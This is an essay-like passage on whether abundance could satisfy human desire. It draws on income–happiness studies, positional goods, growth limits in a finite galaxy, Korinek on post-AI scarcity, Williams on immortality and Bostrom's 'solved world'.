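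In the comparison between countries by Fors Connolly and colleagues, each doubling of income per head was associated with about 0.93 more points of life satisfaction and 0.61 more points of emotional well-being, both on scales from 0 to 10. On this pattern, a country with an average life satisfaction of 6 at an income of $20,000 per head would average 6.93 at $40,000, 7.86 at $80,000 and 8.79 at $160,000. The first gain of 0.93 points takes an extra $20,000 per head, and the last takes an extra $80,000. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year needs about 35 years for each doubling.

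If average satisfaction kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of income, it would pass 10, the top of the survey scale, before the fifth doubling. The measured relationship therefore has to flatten eventually, even if people never stop benefiting from higher incomes.

The logarithm also explains why many people have seen plateaus that were not there, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton point out in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). On a graph with income in dollars, the curve rises steeply and then seems to level off, because an extra $1,000 is a tiny proportional increase at high incomes. A $100 raise means less to a financial executive than to someone on the minimum wage, but doubling their incomes might affect both about equally.

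### The plateau at $75,000

Kahneman and Deaton nevertheless found a plateau that did not depend on how they graphed the data. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. They also said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day.

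Ladder scores rose with income across the whole income range, but daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 of a rung higher on the ladder than people with $90,000 to $120,000, but the two groups' rates of reporting positive feelings differed by less than half a percentage point. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

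Killingsworth (2021) came to the opposite conclusion about feelings in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose smartphones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt right then on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The slope of feelings against log income was practically the same for incomes up to $80,000 (0.109) and above that (0.110).

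Killingsworth suspected that the plateau in earlier studies came from their yes-or-no questions. In those studies, more than 70 per cent of answers from even the poorest respondents already recorded the highest possible level of positive feeling, so richer people had little room to score higher. His own method recorded feelings as they happened and left plenty of room for higher scores. But his sample was not representative and left out everyone without a job.

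Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed the smartphone reports. They ranked people by happiness within each income band, then compared people of the same rank across bands. For those at the 15th percentile, who were less happy than 85 per cent of people with similar incomes, happiness rose with income at a slope of 1.90 up to $100,000. Above that, the slope was 0.34, which they could not distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slopes were 1.33 and 1.21, so happiness kept rising at nearly the same rate. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

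Both original findings were therefore partly right. The plateau exists, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. The yes-or-no questions detected it because they mostly measured unhappiness. A contented person and an elated one both say that they enjoyed yesterday. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a test of mental ability so easy that it can detect dementia but can't tell healthy people apart. They suggest that the miseries left at high incomes may be ones that money doesn't relieve, such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression. However, the study compared different people at each income and didn't follow anyone as their income rose, so the unhappy people at $200,000 may be unhappy for different reasons from those at $50,000.

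Whether or not happiness plateaus, the whole effect of income on it is small. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, typical happiness rose by about five points on a scale of 100, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. At that rate, someone at 70 would need about 24 more doublings to reach 100, or roughly seventeen million times their income. On this curve, more money always raises happiness, but the gains soon become negligible. For money and feelings, this supports the weaker version of the exhaustion view. What rich people still want may not be trivial, since much of it may be things that money can't buy.

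Some of those five points may not be due to money, because cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. Lindqvist and colleagues used Swedish lottery prizes to test this, converting each prize into the yearly income it could provide over twenty years. Measured this way, the effect of the prizes on happiness was about a third of the difference between richer and poorer people in the same sample. For life satisfaction, the effect and the difference were about the same size.

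Later work has covered a wider range of incomes but hasn't settled the dispute. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found that the upward trend continued. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he takes this as evidence against the worry that "we're not chasing what really makes us happy". That conclusion is a little hasty, because the comparison can't separate the effects of wealth from the traits of people who become wealthy.

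*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, however, cites analyses of an American time-use survey and a long-running German household survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* disputes a finding by Andrew Jebb and colleagues that people around the world reach an income beyond which more money does not improve their well-being. The case for a general plateau now looks weak, but the size of income's effect on daily happiness is still uncertain.

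### Contented people with little money

People with few modern goods can still report high life satisfaction, which suggests that satisfaction doesn't depend mainly on having such goods. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Many of them are Indigenous, and they live mostly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. At most sites, the estimated income was below $1,000 a year per person. (Eric Galbraith is an earth scientist, not the economist who wrote *The Affluent Society*.)

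Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers at Chiredzi in Zimbabwe to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. Nine of the 19 sites had averages above 7. In the worldwide Gallup poll, only countries with more than $40,000 per head scored that high.

Part of this gap probably comes from the questions. Galbraith's interviewers asked how satisfied people were with their lives, whereas Gallup uses the ladder, which tends to get lower answers. In a recent survey that used a satisfaction question, scores were a point higher than Gallup's for the same countries, and the difference may be greater in poor countries. Subtracting a point from Galbraith's scores would still leave four of the sites above 7. The interviewers also adapted the wording to each place, and at some sites they used a drawn line instead of numbers. Galbraith and colleagues found no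 significant difference between sites with and without these aids, but with only 19 sites they could have missed one.

The incomes are also rough estimates. Only 64 per cent of households had received any cash during the study, so the researchers priced ten kinds of bought possessions, such as machetes, phones and motorbikes, and inferred an income from the total. That figure excludes food people grow or catch themselves, so they are less poor than $1,000 a year suggests, though still far poorer than people in rich countries.

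Even here, people with more possessions tended to be slightly more satisfied, but possessions explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction between individuals. Adding each person's village to the analysis raised the figure to 35 per cent. Galbraith's team suggests that social support, trust and contact with nature may account for the high scores, though the interviews did not test this.

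Other studies of such societies have mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* mentions earlier work in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high well-being, with the most traditional Maasai the most satisfied. But *Happy just because* found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and cautions that people express happiness differently across cultures. Taken together, the studies suggest that some communities are highly satisfied with very little money, roughly as Epicurus would have predicted. Many people in these communities own phones and know a good deal about what richer people have, so ignorance of modern goods can't fully explain their contentment.

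### Satisfaction and desire

Everyone in these studies could buy only what was already on sale. Just eight of the Swedish respondents had won more than a million dollars, and even the wealthiest Americans can't buy a cure for ageing. Comparing rich and poor people in the same year also keeps the range of goods fixed. In Trammell's society of horse owners, such a comparison could measure how much happier people with a hundred horses are than people with ten, but not what any of them would gain from an antibiotic or a novel.

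Surveys repeated over decades cover the arrival of new goods, but the ladder question may hide their effect. Its top rung is the best possible life respondents can imagine for themselves. A caveman who has just received meat, fire and a safe cave might put himself on rung 10. A woman today who has all of these, plus antibiotics and novels, might choose rung 7 because she can imagine a world without cancer. Her lower score wouldn't mean she was worse off. If standards rise in this way, Trammell and Jones could be right that American lives have improved several times over since 1940, even though Easterlin found no clear rise in happiness during part of that period.

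Flat satisfaction is also compatible with growing desire. Suppose people's satisfaction depends on the share of their wants that they have met. Someone who has met seven of ten wants is then as satisfied as someone who has met seventy of a hundred. If wants and the means to meet them grow at the same rate, wants can keep growing, as the expansion view predicts, while satisfaction stays level indefinitely. But satisfaction would also stay level if people had stopped forming new wants long ago and had grown used to what they had. Rising satisfaction is just as hard to interpret, since people might be getting more of what they want or wanting less.

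To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask people what else they want and how much it matters to them. Kelly's contented Himalayan villagers would probably have scored well on any of these surveys, and their scores would not have shown that they wanted to leave.

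## Desires that abundance cannot meet

Surveys can't settle whether people would keep wanting things if output grew for ever, but no amount of output could satisfy certain desires for everybody. People may want to outrank their neighbours, to have one particular person's love or the only original of a painting, or own a fortune that never stops growing. Technology can overcome some of the obstacles to these desires much better than others.

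### Positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth brings rich societies so little satisfaction because it supplies only part of what people want. His "positional economy" covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or prone to crowding as more people use them (quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). Rising productivity can keep increasing supply in the rest of the economy, which he called material.

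Hirsch's best-known image is of a crowd at a parade, where one spectator on tiptoe sees better, but nobody does once everyone stands on tiptoe. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) illustrates the point with ice hockey, which any number of fans can watch on television, though only a few can have seats at the match. Similarly, a degree helps less in getting an elite job once the other applicants have one too. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch names social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions as things that growth can never supply enough of.

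Hirsch's category includes more than strictly positional goods, whose value depends on having more, or better, than other people. One test for a strictly positional good is whether its owner would mind if everyone else had one too. A man who wants a cottage in a quiet valley because he dislikes crowds wouldn't mind, and a genie could give every family its own valley. But if he wants a cottage where nobody else can afford to live, the genie can't give everyone what he wants. Education is partly positional. Hirsch's son Donald, writing for the University of Ferrara page twenty-five years later, points out that wider schooling can make a whole economy more productive, even while people use their qualifications to get ahead of one another.

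Technology cannot satisfy everyone's strictly positional desires. Suppose ten people care only about their income as a multiple of the group's average. The ten multiples always add up to ten, because the incomes add up to ten times the average. One person's multiple can therefore rise only if somebody else's falls. If a machine makes everyone a thousand times richer, every multiple stays the same. Keynes similarly said that relative needs might be insatiable.

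### How much people care about rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure this in a survey published in 1998. They asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, Solnick and Hemenway gave their twelve questions to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48 per cent preferred the world where they would earn less money but more than other people.

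It is tempting to infer that abundance would do nothing for about half of these people, but their answers don't imply that. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln y − s ln z,

where y is their own income, z is other people's, and s is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much comparison matters to them. Moving from the first world to the second doubles y, which adds ln 2. It also multiplies z by eight, which subtracts s ln 8, or 3s ln 2. So the person chooses the lower income whenever s is greater than one third. Now suppose everyone's income doubles together. The person gains (1 − s) ln 2, so someone with s just above a third keeps nearly two-thirds of the benefit that they would get if comparison didn't matter to them at all. The formula is only one possibility, but it shows that a fairly modest concern with rank is enough to produce the striking answer.

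A later survey of the same kind, reported on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is more troubling for hopes that abundance can satisfy people. At the incomes above, 33 per cent chose the positional world. The share rose to 48 per cent when the choice was between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000. The deciding value of s in the formula is one third in both cases, so the rise suggests that people care more about rank when they imagine themselves richer.

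People care more about rank in some parts of life than in others. *Mea Culpa*, on Overcoming Bias, cites a random sample of Swedes who cared a good deal about relative income and relative cars, but much less about relative leisure and car safety. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) found the most positional answers in a large German sample for household income and the IQ of one's children. A world of clever children could satisfy a parent who wants a clever child, but not one who wants the cleverest child in the class.

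All these people were choosing between imaginary worlds. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that their answers depend on how researchers ask the questions and how much respondents know, and argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The choices of Kelly's Himalayan villagers fit this argument, since those who left for the city presumably expected to start near the bottom there.

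*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports experiments with real goods in which people were willing to pay more for a thing as more people were barred from having it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports that the amount people would pay roughly doubled when they learned that a random group would have no chance to buy the same product. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so they couldn't infer anything from it about the product's quality. They seem to have liked having what others could not. Technology can't give everyone that pleasure with the same good, because it requires someone to go without.

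### Many contests and artificial rivals

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are inherently scarce but finds Hirsch too pessimistic about it, partly because people don't all compete for the same things. Someone who will never be rich may still be the best climber or vegetable grower in town.

A large supply of contests can satisfy people who want to be good at something and to beat a few rivals at it, but not people who all want to be more important than everyone else. If ten people enter each contest and one wins, people who each enter ten contests will average one win. A machine that knew everyone's talents could perhaps match the contestants so that each of them won something. But people also compare contests. If everyone can be the champion of some game, being a champion no longer distinguishes anyone, and people compete over whose game matters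 most.

Simulated worlds would be a more drastic solution. In a 2009 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan admitted that we can't all rule the same infinite universe, but saw no reason why each person couldn't preside over a simulated utopia of their own.

Whether knowing that the subjects are artificial would spoil the experience depends on what the emperor wanted. Many people enjoy beating a chess program because the game still tests their skill. Spectators seem to care more about whether the players are human. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) expects football fans to be less impressed when superhuman robots beat a human team, because fans want to watch people they can identify with push human limits. He allows that robots may get their own leagues.

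The desire to be superior to other people is harder to satisfy, even with artificial rivals. If the rivals have no desires or feelings, the winner has nobody to be superior to. Designers could give them real minds and a real wish to win, but then every victory would leave someone's wish unmet, and the disappointment would only have moved to people created to bear it. Designers could instead make rivals who don't mind losing. That might suit a player who wants a good game, but it wouldn't satisfy an emperor who wants his rivals to envy him.

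The desire for attention is similarly hard to satisfy. Adam Smith, whom Shaharit quotes, thought that people pursue riches largely "to be observed, to be attended to". Suppose each of eight billion people wanted a human audience of a thousand for one hour a day. Each person would then have to spend an average of a thousand hours a day in other people's audiences. Artificial audiences would remove the shortage, and they may be just as good for an actor who wants to rehearse, but they wouldn't satisfy an actor who wants people to know her name.

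### Wishes that contradict each other

A gambler who wants both a guaranteed win and a game whose outcome is open has two wishes that not even a genie could grant together. Two people's desires can also conflict this way, even if each desire is possible on its own.

Some desires contradict each other, and no amount of power can satisfy them all. Suppose Ada and Bruno have quarrelled for years, and each wishes to have the last word. A genie could grant either wish but not both, because if Ada speaks last, Bruno doesn't. If the genie made them speak at the same moment, neither would speak after the other. If it let the quarrel go on for ever, there would be no last word. It could put each of them in a private world with an imitation of the other who finally falls silent. Both would be happy, but neither real person would have conceded anything to the other. Or it could stop Bruno caring, which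 would remove his wish without granting it.

Nobody knows how many human wishes conflict in this way. Shortages cause some quarrels that look like contradictions. If two farmers both want the only well in a village, giving each a well would end the quarrel, unless one of them wants the other to have to ask for water.

Wishes about love often involve a contradiction even before we consider a second person's wishes. Clara, for example, wants Daniel to love her of his own accord. Rewiring his brain to make him adore her would not give her what she asked for. The genie would do better to arrange for them to meet on a good day, as a tactful friend might. If it could predict Daniel perfectly, it might search millions of possible meetings for one that would lead him to fall in love with her. People disagree about whether he would then love her freely. Arguably he would if acting on one's own reasons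 is enough for freedom, since he would be responding to what Clara is really like, but not if freedom requires that nobody else has fixed the outcome. There may also be no meeting that would lead Daniel to love Clara without some change to his character. Even if there is one, the genie cannot grant both their wishes if Daniel wishes never to love anyone but his late wife.

A convincing substitute might satisfy some people. Korinek thinks many will prefer a human therapist or childminder to an equivalent machine because they value an authentic connection. But as machines improve, choosing a human will mean giving up more quality, and he expects demand for some human-provided services to fall. This seems plausible for therapy but less so for Clara, who wants Daniel himself rather than the best available source of affection.

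### The only original

Even technology that could make eight billion atomically exact copies of the *Mona Lisa* could not give everyone the original. The copies would satisfy anyone who only wanted to look at the painting, but Leonardo painted only the original, and a copy can't acquire that history. Korinek suggests that people care about originals partly because their scarcity makes them status symbols. That part of the desire is positional, but status doesn't explain every attachment to an original. A woman might keep her grandfather's watch and refuse an identical one, even though nobody else wants it and she never shows it to anyone.

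Sharing a unique object is of limited help when many people want to own it. If eight billion people each owned the *Mona Lisa* in turn for one second, the last person would wait about 250 years.

An experiment with art prints suggests that uniqueness adds more value when a person made the work. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on prints described as involving more or less AI. Being one of a kind, rather than one of many copies, raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent and of AI-generated work by 21 per cent. Imas thinks the bidders saw anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, regardless of how many copies they were told existed. He predicts that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their income on things whose value depends on the person who provides them.

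Trammell objected in a comment beneath Imas's essay that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on them. The likely reason is that inventors have come up with other things to buy. Imas had already replied to a similar point about craftsmen, saying that people chose cheap factory goods when most households were still short of money, and that richer households may go back to handmade ones. Both could be right about different periods. But if Trammell is right about the long run, new goods may keep drawing people's attention away from things that abundance can't supply, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

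### Growth in a finite universe

Some people want something to keep growing, such as their wealth, their knowledge or the number of their descendants. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky adapts an argument from Hanson to calculate how soon ordinary economic growth would exhaust the galaxy's resources.

If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, its output rises by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

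The highest common estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the Sun, or about 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. A hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, weighs 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, so the galaxy contains at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. The economy would therefore have to produce about six times today's world output from every atom in the galaxy. It could not reach most of them, since light takes much longer than 8,200 years to cross the Milky Way.

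Expanding into space delays the limit without removing it. At best, an economy could spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, so the volume it has reached after t years would grow in proportion to t³. Its annual growth rate would be 3/t, which is 2 per cent after 150 years and only 0.03 per cent after 10,000. There is also a limit to how much better each atom can be used. In a discussion of *This Can't Go On*, readers counted bits of information instead of atoms, using the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region can hold. They estimated the galaxy's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. An economy that began with a single bit and grew at 2 per cent a year would fill it in about 12,400 years.

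A person who wants 2 per cent more every year and lives to eighty needs her income to grow only about fivefold, so the limit need not worry her. It matters to people who expect to live for thousands of years, or who want the same growth for all their descendants.

It also applies more clearly to output than to value. A composer can write a better quartet with the same paper and ink, and Caplan argued in his Econlib post that economics is about value, not matter. In a second Econlib (2009) post, he imagined a universe containing only one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever that person thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

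In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered by asking what risks anyone would take to live that well. His example, with faster growth over 10,000 years, requires a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. Someone at subsistence who values income by its square root could be offered a choice between twenty times her income, which is about today's world average, and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that gives her the 10¹⁴⁰ standard of living only if they all come up 1. The sure offer is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the gamble is worth 10⁷⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁹, or 10, so she should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no human could enjoy anything, in virtual reality or outside it, enough to justify that choice.

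He is probably right that she would refuse the dice, but her refusal doesn't show that value has a ceiling. Suppose she values income by its logarithm, which has no ceiling. The sure offer is then worth ln 20, or about 3, and the astronomical prize about 322. She should gamble only if her chance of winning is better than about one in 108, so she would turn down Hanson's dice. The example does show how little a person like her gains from vast increases in income. Making her 10⁷⁰ times richer adds 161 to the value of her income, and adding another 161 would require multiplying her income by 10⁷⁰ again. In a galaxy with fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms she may never become that rich, so the value of her income has a practical limit even though her preferences don't imply one.

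Value could still grow faster than the supply of matter if people got far more of it from each atom. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, grants that this is possible in theory. He imagines that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and then imagines a year made up of about 32 million such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times present output, and growth of 2 per cent would reach it in roughly 9,000 years. For growth to continue after that, life would have to become better still. Karnofsky concludes that this would require redesigning human experience from the bottom up. His argument appeals to intuition and leaves open what redesigned minds could value, but it makes it hard to believe that people with brains like ours could enjoy 2 per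 cent more every year for ever.

### Why scarcity would outlast the need for human work

Korinek similarly argues that some goods will stay scarce however productive machines become. He assumes that AI systems can do any intellectual work a human can, and that robots soon do all the physical work. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he argues that some prices will stay above zero even then. He therefore disagrees with the many people in Silicon Valley who expect such machines to bring a "post-scarcity" society.

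His argument depends on which things machines can reproduce. He expects computer chips and robots to get cheaper because machines can make more of both. But machines can't make more land on Earth, and energy and raw materials are limited, at least for a time. Fusion power might ease the energy shortage, and tall buildings use less land. He suggests that matter itself, or the equivalent energy, may be the last thing that nobody can reproduce.

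Technology also can't make everything cheap relative to everything else. Suppose a house costs as much as ten robots today. If robots become a hundred times cheaper and the price of the house stays the same, the house will cost as much as a thousand robots. People whose income comes from robots, or from work that robots can do, would then find houses harder to afford.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* is more optimistic about materials. It adopts Deutsch's principle that resources are finite only because people lack knowledge, and treats physical shortages as problems of information. Uranium partly supports this, since knowledge turned a little-used metal into fuel. But no discovery adds atoms to the galaxy, so the principle is much more convincing for the next few centuries than for the next 8,200 years. The paper also predicts that as machines meet more needs, status will become the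 main source of value, and proof that a person helped make something will be a luxury in itself.

Some scarcity is a policy choice. Korinek points out that patents and copyrights put a price on medicines and films that cost almost nothing to copy, and that governments may want to reconsider these protections if AI produces new ideas much faster.

Something can have a price above zero without anyone going without something important. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek imagines telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be twenty times richer. They would have found it inconceivable and might have called it the end of scarcity, yet people today still have to choose what to buy. Korinek therefore prefers the term "material abundance". If a year's electricity cost a minute's income, it would still be scarce in his sense, but hardly anyone would notice the expense.

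Korinek's definition also makes scarcity depend on what people want. If everyone were as content as Stoicus, nobody would pay for another acre, and the price of spare land would fall to zero even though no machine could make more of it. So the claim that scarcity will always remain is true only if somebody will always want more. The desire for a better address than one's neighbours' is enough to keep up the price of the best land. The buyers could also be machines. Korinek thinks an economy could be entirely "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", and if machines were bidding for energy to build more machines, energy would have a price even after every human had stopped wanting more of it.

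## Boredom and purpose when problems are solved

A person might stop wanting things without having got everything they wanted. Kurzweil's gambler tired of a casino where he always won, and someone who lived long enough might tire of everything. They would then have no wishes left, as the exhaustion view predicts, but only because nothing seemed worth wishing for. Other people might keep plenty of interests but find that machines had left them nothing useful to do, much as a retired surgeon may love her garden but miss being needed. Boredom can also occur without uselessness, since a surgeon whose patients need her may still be bored with her work.

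### Elina Makropulos

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument about boredom in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). "The Makropulos Case" takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. She is now 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

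Williams starts from the reasons people have to stay alive. A woman may want a dentist to fill her tooth next week, but only because she expects to be alive next week, so this desire gives her no reason to make sure that she is. If she wants to finish her novel, on the other hand, she has a reason to live long enough to do it. Williams called desires of the second kind categorical. He thought they explain why death is usually a misfortune, so he was not recommending an early one. His argument concerns a life that never ends:

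1. People have reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. Someone whose character stays the same can have only a limited range of these, and an endless life would exhaust them.
3. If their character changes enough to supply new ones, the later life may not be theirs, or may not be one they now have any reason to want.
4. So an endless life would eventually give nobody a reason to continue it.

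Elina illustrates the second premise. In Williams's view, everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of 42 with her character had already happened to her. The third premise rests on his two conditions for wanting to live for ever. The one who survives must be the same person, and the life ahead must bear some relation to the aims that make that person want to survive now.

The third premise is weaker, because people change gradually. A girl of fifteen who longs to be an actress may be a contented beekeeper at sixty, and nobody thinks the girl has died. If a tenth of a person's categorical desires fade each decade and new ones replace them, 35 per cent of the original desires remain after a century and about half of one per cent after five centuries. At every point she has strong reasons to want the next ten years, but almost none of her present desires concern her life five hundred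 years from now. She might therefore never have a reason to stop living, even without much reason to want to live forever.

Williams's argument bears on unbounded desire because its third premise allows that new desires could keep arising. He objects that these desires might belong to a different person, which is close to Vinge's worry about a mind that has grown beyond recognition.

### Pleasures that come back

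In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the American philosopher John Martin Fischer disputed the second premise. He argued that some pleasures are self-exhausting. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again. But the pleasures of food, music, sex or prayer are repeatable after a suitable interval. Someone who would soon hate a quartet if they heard it all day might enjoy it indefinitely if they heard it twice a year among many other pleasures.

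The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems, gives a similar example, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. That many cups works out to just over two a day. If each cup were permanently less enjoyable than the last by one part in 100,000, the birthday cup would still give about a fifth of the original pleasure, but after a thousand years almost none would be left. So Fischer needs pleasures to recover completely if they are to last for ever, but over a life of two hundred years they could fade slightly with each repetition and still be enjoyable.

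Williams could reply that people want tea if they are going to be alive, but few would stay alive for it. This seems right about a single cup, but less so about a life of music, meals and friends, which many old people give as their reason for wanting another year. People also care about things other than their own pleasure. A mother who wants her daughter to do well has a reason to stay alive and help, and repetition doesn't obviously weaken that desire.

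Even if Fischer is right, his argument gives the expansion view little support. The tea drinker wants the same things every week, much like the man with the leaky jars in Plato's parable. The tea drinker's life stays worth living because his old wants recur, and he needs no new ones.

Other replies to Williams rely on desires that can never be fully satisfied. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and who might never learn everything or tire of learning. Some philosophers say the same of love and self-improvement. Williams had considered intellectual inquiry and was unpersuaded. He thought that if someone becomes so absorbed in it that he loses himself, it is again unclear that he is the one living for ever. But this takes "loses himself" rather literally, since a chemist who forgets the time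 in her laboratory is still the same person.

1000-Word Philosophy also mentions the suggestion that people could renew their categorical desires by forgetting they had satisfied them. This works well for detective stories but is less attractive for more important experiences. A man who forgot his first marriage to fall in love again would lose much of the life he was trying to prolong.

Williams also set a very high standard by requiring that an endless life contain something that makes boredom unthinkable. As Burley (2009) reports, Fischer objected that nobody demands this of an ordinary life, which can be well worth living despite some tedious years. The objection works for temporary boredom, but permanently running out of worthwhile pursuits would be different, and endless time makes even an unlikely misfortune hard to avoid. If the chance of permanent boredom were 1 per cent in each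 century, a person would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten thousand years and almost no chance of avoiding it for a hundred thousand. But Elina could stop taking the elixir. If others could also stop, the danger would be a reason to keep that choice open, but a poor reason to refuse the first three hundred years.

### The solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well. In the resulting world, which he calls "solved", human labour is obsolete and human effort serves no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". People can also alter their own nature as they please.

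Much of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* depends on a distinction between shallow and deep redundancy, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom considers it a relatively superficial problem, which a culture of hobbies, arts, sport and conversation could solve, much as Keynes hoped. Deep redundancy affects hobbies too. People would no longer need to exercise, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study, because an AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

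The reasoning applies to many leisure activities. A man who runs to stay fit loses that reason once a machine can keep him fit in his sleep. If he runs because he likes how it feels, a machine could give him the feeling in bed. But if he wants to have run ten miles himself, no machine can do it for him. So machines in a solved world could do not quite everything better than people, because some aims require a person to do the thing himself. It is harder to say whether enough of these aims are worth having.

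According to The Independent, Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, richness of experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their culture. The first two need no effort. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the example of walking through the woods at sunrise and feeling the joy a parent feels at the birth of a first child. Machines could also improve people's minds so that they appreciated art far more than is now possible. Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss such bliss merely because drugs, the nearest thing available today, are tawdry.

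Bostrom is unsure whether people would run out of art. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^430,000 sequences of 100,000 words, while someone who read a book a day for a billion years would read fewer than 10¹² books. But nearly all the sequences are gibberish, and many of the rest differ only trivially, so a reader could run out of important differences long before running out of books. Bostrom suggests that people might then adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to enjoy finer distinctions. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which repeats itself at one level and keeps changing at another. Adjusting one's standards looks like learning to want what one can get, although wine tasters do something similar and people don't usually consider them worse off for it.

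Artificial purpose is a goal that people adopt, or that an AI designs for them, because they want something to aim at. Nobody needs to climb Everest, and a helicopter could already take climbers partway, but they still care about getting up on foot. Such goals may not satisfy people who want to make a difference. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save, but he finds such solutions gimmicky. The problem seems to be that the first person creates the sadness only to give the climber something to do, and could call it off at any time.

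Ties between people don't have this fault. A father whose daughter wants him at her concert has a reason to go, and she didn't invent that wish just to keep him busy. If she wants her father there, a robot can't go in his place. The Independent gives the examples of caring for a loved one and making a gift by hand. Alexander mentions a grandmother who hoped that her descendants would remember her, which only they can do. Such purposes survive because one person's desire is about another person, which is also why the genie found it so hard to grant Clara's wish for Daniel's love.

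None of this amounts to producing much value in the world, which some philosophers think a meaningful life requires. Hammerton discusses Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires people to be orientated towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would fail this test, but replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, and asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton notes that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning would allow for meaningful lives there, and does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals. Hammerton also finds no account in Bostrom of how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. Both gaps are serious. A doctor whose patients would otherwise have died seems to have had something that a devoted admirer of medicine lacks, and it is hard to say how much beauty the admirer would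 need to make up for it.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. He imagines a computer that can predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they will be able to lift in two years. Athletes with redesigned bodies would also spend much of their effort arguing about which redesigns were fair. The disputes over fairness seem worse than the predictions, because nobody can hold a race without some agreement about what counts as running. Most people who enter a marathon already know that they will lose, and a runner could refuse to look at the forecast.

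Bostrom also mentions zones where people could suspend utopia, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if the dying climber changes his mind and calls for help. Leaving him there would ignore what he now wants most, but if rescuers come, the danger was never quite real. Residents would have to settle such questions among themselves, so Alexander suggests that politics might outlast most other sources of purpose.

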